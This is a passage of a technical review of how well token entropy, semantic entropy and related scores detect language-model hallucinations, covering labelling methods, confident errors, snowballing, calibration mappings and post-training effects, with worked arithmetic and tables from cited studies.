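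Some features of the results call for caution. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical AUROCs on four of the eight tasks, to a hundredth of a percentage point, even though perplexity uses one answer and entropy uses five. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.5, although many are close. Detectors with no skill should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so the benchmark may report each score in whichever direction works better. Someone using a detector on a new task would have to know in advance whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong answer. The labels for code also come from a judge model, although running the code would have been a more direct test.

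A high score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is false. *HalluEntity* (2025) uses labels for individual entities to test whether token scores can locate the false name or date in a longer text. This is harder than ranking short answers, and closer to what a reader checking a biography would need. Scores based only on single-token probabilities tended to flag too many entities. Scores that also used the surrounding text did better, but still left a lot of room for improvement.

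### When the labels are wrong

Many studies have labelled answers by comparing their words with those of a reference answer. A popular choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the F1 score combines the two:

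$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Researchers then choose a threshold, such as 0.3, and count anything below it as a hallucination.

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has an F1 score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of one sixth, so its F1 score is 0.29 and it counts as a hallucination. Any correct answer of six or more words fails in the same way when the reference is one word. False answers can also pass. If the reference is "12 May 1820", the answer "12 May 1825" passes with a score of 0.67.

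In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labelling method matters by labelling answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The biggest change for perplexity was on NQ-Open with Mistral, where its AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with the judge. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower figure. Relative to the original figure, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

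The averages over three question sets are less dramatic:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

For Llama, all three scores did slightly better with the judge's labels. So the link between entropy and correctness doesn't disappear when the labels improve, and bad labels can hide a real relationship as well as create a false one. Semantic entropy had the highest average in every column, though it did poorly against CES, so the ranking of methods evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

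The prompt also affects how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. Adding five example questions with answers raised the score of length-normalised entropy for Llama from 0.617 to 0.759 with the judge's labels. A plausible reason is that the examples fix the format of the answers, so uncertainty about wording obscures less of the uncertainty about facts.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.72 against their labels and ROUGE-L scored 0.14. Both would probably score higher on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. About a quarter of the answers that the judge marked as hallucinations were correct according to the human labels.

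### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes can favour one score over another, but doesn't always. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) work out when it does in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that are actually right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually wrong. AUROC compares one answer from each labelled group, so there are four cases. With probability $ab$, both labels are correct and the comparison works as intended. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, both labels are incorrect and the comparison is reversed. In the other two cases, only one label is correct, so the answers are either both right or both wrong.

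If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score once we know whether an answer is right, those last two cases are coin flips. Adding up the four cases and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both kinds of label are 90% reliable, a true AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. By this formula, a measured AUROC of 0.65 would correspond to a true one of about 0.69. Villani and colleagues report that CES is robust to noisy labels, but they corrupted only the labels used to estimate $F$, not the test labels, so their experiment doesn't rule out this effect.

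The formula doesn't hold when the same property of an answer affects both its score and whether it is mislabelled. The measured AUROC is too high if answers with low uncertainty are more likely to be mislabelled as right, and too low if they are more likely to be mislabelled as wrong. The size of this error differs between scores, so it can change how they rank.

Length can produce a large error of this kind. A hypothetical set of 100 answers has 50 right and 50 wrong. In each group, 25 answers have one word and 25 have six, so length is unrelated to truth and its real AUROC is 0.5. The answers are then labelled with ROUGE-L, using one-word references that share no words with the wrong answers. Only the 25 short right answers pass. The 75 answers labelled wrong include 50 long ones, so a randomly chosen answer labelled wrong is longer than one labelled right two thirds of the time and equally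 long otherwise. Counting ties as half, length gets an AUROC of 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four question sets, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and seven ways of labelling the answers. Labels based on ROUGE-L F1 had correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 with answer length, depending on the threshold, while labels from a large judge model had almost none. The probability of the whole answer also had a correlation with length of about 0.9 in absolute value, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. For mean token entropy, the correlation was only about 0.1, so length bias is a much smaller problem for it than for scores that add up surprisal over an answer.

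Four people labelled each of 450 answers. The judge model's agreement with individual annotators, on the same scale as before, was 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. ROUGE-L's agreement was about 0.2 with a threshold of 0.3 and zero with a threshold of 0.5. The models had to answer in complete sentences, which overlap little with a short reference answer.

### Does answer length predict errors?

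The two studies agree that ROUGE-L is a bad source of labels, but they disagree about how well answer length indicates hallucination. Janiak and colleagues find that simple measures, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length, can match or beat semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues find that length looks competitive when word overlap supplies the labels but ranks last when judge models do. They attribute much of its apparent success to the word-overlap labels.

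The studies may be measuring different things. Santilli and colleagues told every model to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so length could vary little with what the model knew. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers without requiring a sentence, so a model could write one word when it knew the answer and an explanation when it didn't. A standard deviation also measures how much several answers to the same question differ, so it is partly a crude measure of consistency, and its success doesn't necessarily mean that long answers are false.

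Refusals could also make length a better predictor of "hallucinations", though not of false statements. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence explaining that the model can't answer is much longer than a name or a date.

The same rule can make entropy look worse, because models trained to refuse often do so with low entropy. Suppose entropy separates false answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75. If refusals make up a fifth of the answers labelled wrong, and a refusal has higher entropy than a right answer only 20% of the time, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.64. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding refusals, but their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Janiak and colleagues.

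In a third measurement, by Villani and colleagues, answer length had a median AUROC of 0.56 and mean entropy had 0.65, using labels from judge models. This is closer to the view of Santilli and colleagues: length carries some information about errors in short answers, but less than entropy does. Since the result depends on the prompt and on how a study treats refusals, any test of an entropy score should report the AUROC of length on the same answers.

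## When is a model wrong with low entropy?

An AUROC well below 1 means that many wrong answers have lower entropy than many right ones. These errors are the most serious for a system that prefers low entropy, because it would keep them. Their causes include falsehoods repeated in the training text, facts that have changed since training, prompts that lead the model away from answers it can normally give, and earlier errors in the same text that make later ones likely.

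### Learned falsehoods and outdated facts

Log-loss training gives a high probability to whatever the documents agree on, so a model can learn a widely repeated falsehood as firmly as a truth. A larger model may copy the falsehood more faithfully. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions on which larger models scored lower because they imitated those misconceptions.

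A model can also give an outdated answer with low entropy. Suppose every document in the training text names the same prime minister, and she resigns a month after training ends. The model's parameters stay the same, so the entropy of its answer is the same as when the answer was true. If she had resigned shortly before training ended, perhaps 10% of the documents would name her successor. A model that copied those frequencies would still give the old name a probability of 0.9, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. Entropy can indicate that the documents disagree, but not which ones are more recent.

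### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that neither ignorance nor a learned falsehood would explain. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned, and a Gemma base model with 27 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. For each question, they did the following:

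1. They asked it plainly six times, once taking the most likely token at each step and five times sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it consistently matched the reference answer exactly.
2. They asked it again with a different prompt and kept the cases where the model now gave a wrong answer.
3. They measured how certain the model was of the wrong answer and compared this with a threshold.

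The second step used two prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice is smarter, but Bob will answer the questions. The text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. This prompt gives the model a reason to imitate a weak student, so errors on the child's prompt are better evidence.

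The three measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy from ten samples. None of these is token entropy, but token entropy must be low when one token has a very high probability. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the entropy is at most about 0.17 nats at a position where one token has probability 0.99.

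For each measure, the team took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Using equal numbers made the test stricter. With the natural proportions, right answers would have dominated the choice and lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, prompt and measure. For the Mistral base model with the child's prompt, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it.

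These percentages are not very surprising, because any imperfect score puts some errors on the wrong side of the threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers are again normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold is halfway between the two means. A score with an AUROC of 0.90 then leaves 18% of errors above the threshold, and one with 0.70 leaves 36%. The whole range from 10% to 40% corresponds to AUROCs between about 0.96 and 0.64, so an ordinary detector would produce such percentages even without a special class of confident errors.

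The team anticipated this objection and checked whether the same confident errors recurred with both prompts. They divided the number of errors that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in either. Two groups of 100 errors with 40 in common would have an overlap of 40 out of 160, or 25%. These are the overlaps on TriviaQA, using first-token probability:

| Model | Most certain errors | Least certain errors | Random errors |
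|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27% | 18% | 4% |
| Mistral | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Gemma | 23% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 36% | 19% | 8% |

The confident errors overlapped across prompts far more than random groups of the same size, so they aren't just noise. But the least certain errors also overlapped more than random groups, and in the base models they overlapped almost as much as the confident errors. A cautious reading is that certainty about a question, whether high or low, carries over from one prompt to another. In the instruction-tuned models, but not the base models, confident errors recurred about twice as often as uncertain ones.

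Some answers counted as errors are defensible, including two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version first named June Lockhart, from the original series. With the child's prompt, it named Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake, with a probability of 0.89. Another model changed its term for the number of species in an area from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the standard term. Other examples are real mistakes. Llama's instruction-tuned version first answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, then changed its answer to hydrogen, with a probability of 0.98. Models tend to be confident when they are right, so right answers mislabelled as errors will tend to be among the confident errors.

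Confident errors of this kind were also rare compared with right answers. With the child's prompt, the Mistral base model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones to TriviaQA questions whose answers it had learned. If 20% of the errors were above the threshold, about 140 answers, or 0.7% of the total, would be confident errors. If only half of the right answers were also above it, 1.4% of the confident answers would be wrong. The error rate would be higher in ordinary use, because these counts exclude questions whose answers the model hadn't learned.

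### The same errors with ordinary prompts

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025), a follow-up, replaced the unusual prompts with 56 that resembled normal requests. One told the model to rely on verifiable facts and not to speculate. Averaged over seven groups of prompts, between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were above the threshold, depending on the model and measure.

Even an instruction to be accurate could change a right answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but switched to the arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across four kinds of prompt, including the two-student story, the models gave wrong answers to roughly 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

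The follow-up also tested whether "knowing" meant anything more than answering correctly six times. It computed the average difference between the model's activations on right and wrong answers, then added that difference to the activations while the model answered. This method supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer stored. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction, though most errors on known questions remained.

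Among questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so a second model might catch many of the first model's confident mistakes. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, partly because the confident errors were selected for their high certainty. A probe on the model's internal activations did better, especially when its training data contained extra examples of confident errors.

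### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, a model treats its own earlier text as part of the prompt. If it has written that someone was born in Leeds, it may then write that she went to school there. Given the first claim, the model assigns the second a high probability whether or not the first is true, an effect researchers call snowballing.

Chakrabarti argues that a detector that uses only the model's own probabilities can't detect some of these errors. The argument compares the model's distribution $p_M$ with the distribution $p_O$ of a stronger reference model. For each possible token, the disagreement is $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$. If the model draws the token, the average squared disagreement is

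$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

Here $H(p_M, p_O)$ is the average surprisal under the reference model, and $H(p_M)$ is the ordinary token entropy. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies across tokens. Of these quantities, only $H(p_M)$ can be computed from the model alone.

Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reference model gives the same probabilities, the disagreement is zero for both names. If the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average disagreement is 1.76 nats and the variance is 1.74. The model's entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the reference model. That holds for any outside reference, so the algebra doesn't show how often it matters. Entropy might still tend to rise wherever the two models disagree.

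Entropy rises at the start of an error, then quickly falls. Chakrabarti had several models write long answers, and used a version of Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average token entropy was 0.57 nats just before the first false claim and 1.39 at the claim's first token. It then settled at 0.63, losing half of the excess within one token. The standard deviation of the disagreement rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and settled at 0.82, but took about 4.4 tokens to lose half of its excess, so it stayed high only a few tokens longer than entropy did.

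Semantic entropy was also lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim:

| Qwen3 model | First false claim in a run | Later false claims in the run | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

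The drop was 28% to 34%, and the later claims made up nearly four fifths of the false claims in the comparison. This is a serious weakness for a detector that uses one threshold for the whole text. But the comparison leaves out true claims. If semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, because there is more text to narrow down what comes next, the detector might separate true from false claims just as well as before. Comparing the AUROC for early and late claims would settle this, but Chakrabarti leaves that to future work.

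False claims tend to appear near each other. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would differences in accuracy between topics. A model may be accurate about someone's career but often wrong about their childhood, and its errors about the childhood would then appear together even if none of them caused the next.

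An intervention gives better evidence of a causal link. Where a model strongly disagreed with the reference model, Chakrabarti adjusted its probabilities to reduce the variance of the disagreement while holding the average fixed. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. The method requires running the larger reference model alongside the smaller one, so it is a test of the mechanism rather than a practical fix. It also lets information from the larger model influence the text.

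The paper's title overstates its findings on model size. Chakrabarti measures the percentage by which the error rate grows from the start of an answer to the end. On one set of questions, this growth was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. But the largest model was more reliable throughout, with its rate of false claims rising from 11% to about 28%, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The biggest increase in percentage points was about 23, for the 4-billion-parameter model.

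### True statements with high entropy

A filter that prefers low entropy would also reject some true statements. Simhi and colleagues found many right answers below their certainty threshold, even on questions that the models had consistently answered correctly. This can happen when a question has several right answers or acceptable wordings, or when the model has only partly retained a fact.

A filter can discard more right answers than wrong ones when right answers are much more common. In the Mistral example, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 27 to 1. A filter that rejected 5% of the right answers would discard about 950 of them, which is more than the total of 691 errors. A stricter threshold removes more of the confident errors but also discards more right answers.

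### What post-training does to entropy

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which can change both entropy and calibration. OpenAI reported an early example in the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which plots the probability that the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. The base model was close to the diagonal, where a perfectly calibrated model would lie, but the version after reinforcement learning was visibly further away.

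Simhi and colleagues saw a related change in Mistral after instruction tuning. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for the base model would therefore let through many more of the tuned model's errors.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the tuned model's right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. If post-training raises the probability of every answer, a higher threshold might work just as well. *HACK* gives the share of errors above the threshold when each version has its own:

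| Measure and question set | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens, TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens, Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

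The share of confident errors rose on both question sets with semantic entropy, but with the two measures based on token probabilities, it rose on TriviaQA and fell on Natural Questions. So post-training changes what a given score means, but its effect on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the measure and the questions.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies longer texts, and calls a model entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the text it writes equals its log-loss on human text. In the earlier example with answers at 90% and 10%, a model that copies these frequencies is entropy-calibrated, because its entropy and log-loss are both 0.33 nats. If training then pushes the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats but the log-loss rises to 0.47, so the model is more certain than its predictions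 justify.

The experiments tested models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code, generating texts of up to 1,024 tokens. In base models, entropy started near the log-loss but rose as the text grew longer, while the log-loss stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models had nearly the same problem on articles and stories, though they did better on code. One proposed reason is that a model occasionally writes a rare token, which makes the context unfamiliar and the next predictions less certain. A threshold set on short answers would therefore flag too much of a base model's long text.

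Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log-loss, much as lowering the temperature does. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. The effect increased with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in every family. Some of the extra log-loss may reflect style, since a model tuned to write like an assistant will predict a human-written short story less well. The result shows that tuning removes variety that exists in human text, but it doesn't show that the model is overconfident about facts.

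In *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, Cheng, Tian and Xu found that the link between entropy per token and variety of meaning was nearly three times as strong after tuning, once they accounted for length, task, prompt and model family. This favours tuned models, because it suggests that less of their remaining entropy comes from differences in wording, a recurring problem in this research. But variety of meaning also includes different correct answers, so a stronger link doesn't guarantee better error detection.

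### Entropy and known odds

For most factual questions, nobody knows what a model's entropy ought to be. Games of chance are an exception. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play". They then repeated the prompts with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. They collected five answers to each version and computed entropy from the top 20 log-probabilities, lumping the rest together. Here are some of the results for GPT-4.1, converted to nats:

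| Prompt | Entropy if all outcomes are equally likely | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for fair or random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Die roll | 1.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Playing card | 3.95 | 1.69 | 2.42 |
| Shakespeare play | 3.66 | 0.62 | 2.07 |

When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of almost 1. When asked to roll a die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the die was described as fair. DeepSeek-Chat also answered "heads" and "4" every time. When asked to choose a card at random, it always picked the seven of hearts, with an average probability of 0.994. Yet both models could explain the correct odds when asked.

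Toney-Wails and Wails counted every answer as valid, so these aren't factual errors. "Heads" is a good reply to "Flip a coin", but as a prediction of a real coin flip it would be right half the time, however low its entropy. Token entropy measures how predictable the model's next word is, which can be very different from how uncertain an event in the world is. The same test also shows that high entropy can be harmless. When asked to throw a dart at a map, GPT-4.1 spread its probability over many countries, and every answer it gave was a real country.

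The study is small and has no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the preference for heads. DeepSeek-Chat's log-probabilities also may not describe the distribution that produced its answers. Its answer to the plain die prompt had an average probability of 0.3, but it answered "4" all five times. If each 4 had a probability of 0.3, that would happen about once in 400 sets of five answers.

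### How often do current models guess?

Most of the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Good figures exist on how often the newest models guess, but not on their entropy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 18 has a rate of 12 out of 30, or 40%.

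Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, but it guesses far more often when it lacks the answer, at a rate of about 57%. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it gets about 12% of questions wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% that it doesn't answer correctly.

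A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

These figures don't measure entropy. Artificial Analysis would count a model as hallucinating whether it invented a new birthday each time or always gave the same wrong date, but only changing the date produces high entropy. Several of the leading models no longer return log-probabilities, so to find out how many of these guesses an entropy filter could catch, someone would have to sample several answers to each question and compare their meanings.

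## What turns an entropy score into a probability of being right?

Entropy can rank answers, but someone deciding whether to rely on an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right, and no fixed formula converts nats into that probability. Suppose a score near 0.3 nats is 1.6 times as common among a model's right answers as among its wrong ones. On an easy set of questions, where the model is right 85% of the time, the odds that an answer with that score is right are 85/15 × 1.6, or about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. On a hard set, where the model is right 30% of the time, the odds are 30/70 × 1.6, or 0.69 to 1, a probability of 41%. The factor of 1.6 can also change from one set to another, and if it falls below 1, answers with that score are wrong more often than the rest.

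Converting an entropy score into a probability of being right requires some answers that people or a judge model have already labelled as right or wrong. The simplest method is to set an entropy threshold and measure what fraction of the answers below it are right. If 90% of 50 such answers are right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 140 answers. The labelled answers can also be used to fit a mapping that gives each score its own probability.

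### Learning a mapping from labelled answers

Srey and colleagues proved that entropy can carry almost no information about correctness, and also tested how much mapping scores to probabilities helps in practice. They used five instruction-tuned models and three question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. For each of ten uncertainty scores, they trained a small neural network to turn the score alone into a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The main part of the network's loss is the log-loss on the right-or-wrong labels. With enough data, this log-loss is lowest when $m$ equals the share of answers with that score that are right. A second term rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones.

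They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into ten bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here are some of the results for entropy:

| Model and question set | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
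|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.735 | 0.739 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-3-4B, PopQA | 0.339 | 0.631 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Ministral-3-8B, PopQA | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

For Qwen on PopQA, low entropy was associated with wrong answers, so a filter that preferred low entropy would have done worse than picking answers at random. The same filter worked reasonably well for Qwen on TriviaQA and very well for Ministral on PopQA.

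The large falls in calibration error are less impressive than they look. The "before" figures depend on how Srey and colleagues turned raw entropy into a confidence score, which they describe only as the inverse of uncertainty. A method can also get a low error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy. When the team corrupted half of the TriviaQA labels, the average calibration error of the ten scores for Ministral still fell by 0.23, compared with 0.17 with clean labels. If corrupting a label means flipping it, the resulting labels contained no information about which answers were right.

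Ministral's error on PopQA was still 0.26 after the mapping, which is too high to treat the output as a probability. One possible reason is that the team used AUROC on a validation set to decide when to stop training. If the raw score already ranks answers well, AUROC has little room to improve, and training can stop before the probabilities are accurate.

### Why a mapping can fix a reversed score but can't add information

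Suppose a model gives 100 low-entropy answers, 30 of them right, and 100 high-entropy answers, 60 of them right. If lower entropy is treated as a sign of being right, the AUROC is 0.35. A mapping fitted to these answers gives the low-entropy ones a probability of 0.3 and the high-entropy ones 0.6, which reverses their order and raises the AUROC to 0.65. The mapping adds no information to the entropy scores, but fitting it required labels to show that the high-entropy answers were more often right. In the Qwen example, reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.661, slightly better than the network's 0.631.

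A mapping has to give two answers with the same score the same probability. If it only rises or only falls with entropy, it can only keep or reverse the order of answers with different scores. In one of Srey and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly answered that nitrogen makes up about 20% of the atmosphere, and the mapping lowered the confidence in that answer from 0.89 to 0.59. In another, the model correctly gave "pinocytosis" as a term for cellular drinking, and the mapping lowered the confidence from 0.63 to 0.42, so the wrong answer still had the higher probability.

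Getting past this limit requires more information. Srey and colleagues found that feeding two scores into the mapping often gave a better ranking than either score alone. They also tested CUE, an earlier method that uses the text as well as the score. For Ministral, CUE raised average AUROC by 0.07, compared with 0.04 for their own mapping, but CUE reduced calibration error less.

### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

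Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.48 across the 15 combinations of model and question set, and was below 0.5 in ten of them. Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.79. After the mapping, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Reversing the order of the scores would raise it only to 0.52, so that can't explain most of the rise.

The relation must therefore change direction somewhere along the scale. Suppose 100 answers have low scores, 100 have medium scores and 100 have high scores, and that 40, 80 and 40 of them are right, respectively. The raw scores have an AUROC of 0.5, but a mapping that gives the middle group the highest probability raises it to 0.68.

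The 2023 formula for semantic entropy could produce a relation that changes direction, because it gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones. A 90% to 10% split scores 1.20 nats and an even split scores 0.69, so a nearly certain model with one stray answer looks more uncertain than one that is evenly divided. Srey and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but don't say which formula they used, how many answers they sampled or how they compared meanings, so this is only a plausible cause.

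Another of their scores, Eigenscore, also measures how much sampled answers differ, but uses the model's hidden states instead of grouping answers by meaning. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.68 and 0.81 for all five models. Disagreement between samples was therefore informative for these models, which suggests that the problem is the grouping or the formula.

### How many labels does a mapping need, and do they transfer?

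With only eight labelled answers from PopQA, the mapping lowered Ministral's average AUROC by 0.51, from 0.77 to about 0.26, evidently because it had learned the wrong direction for most of the scores. The drop almost disappeared with 16 labels but returned with 32 and 64, and the average improved only slightly with 128. On TriviaQA, the drop with eight labels was 0.07. When labels are scarce, a simple curve with a fixed direction is probably safer than a flexible network.

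Labels from one set of questions can help on another. This table gives the average calibration error of Ministral's ten scores:

| Mapping trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A mapping trained on one dataset and used on another was always better calibrated than the raw score, but always worse than a mapping trained on the target dataset. It could also make the ranking worse, as when training on SciQ lowered the average AUROC on PopQA by 0.06. These datasets all contain short factual questions, so a mapping trained on trivia would probably transfer even less well to long documents.

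### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can also judge its own answer, through P(True) or a stated confidence. Averaging Srey and colleagues' raw results over the five models gives these AUROCs:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Entropy did better than self-evaluation on TriviaQA and SciQ but worse on PopQA. For Qwen on PopQA, where lower entropy went with wrong answers, self-evaluation with P(True) reached 0.84. The two approaches fail on different questions, so combining them could work well for someone with labels from both kinds of question.

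Self-evaluation did even better in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, where Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether proposed answers to medical questions were correct. P(True) had a mean AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the model, while token entropy was near chance and fell to 0.46 for Llama-3-8B.

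The comparison may be unfair to entropy. The paper doesn't clearly describe what the model was writing when the team measured entropy. If it was answering the same yes-or-no question, entropy would measure how sure the model was of its answer, but not whether that answer was yes or no. A 95% probability of "yes" and a 95% probability of "no" both have an entropy of 0.20 nats, but P(True) is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

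### Reading the hidden states

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's hidden states to tell true sentences from false ones. They wrote or collected 6,084 sentences on six subjects, such as cities, animals and companies, and always tested the classifier on a subject left out of training. With the best layer of each model, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

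The threshold of 0.5 didn't transfer well to sentences that OPT wrote itself. The classifier labelled about 70% of them true when only about half were, and its accuracy was at most 64%. After Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88, the best accuracy rose to 71%. A classifier's output can need recalibrating as much as entropy does, even though it looks like a probability.

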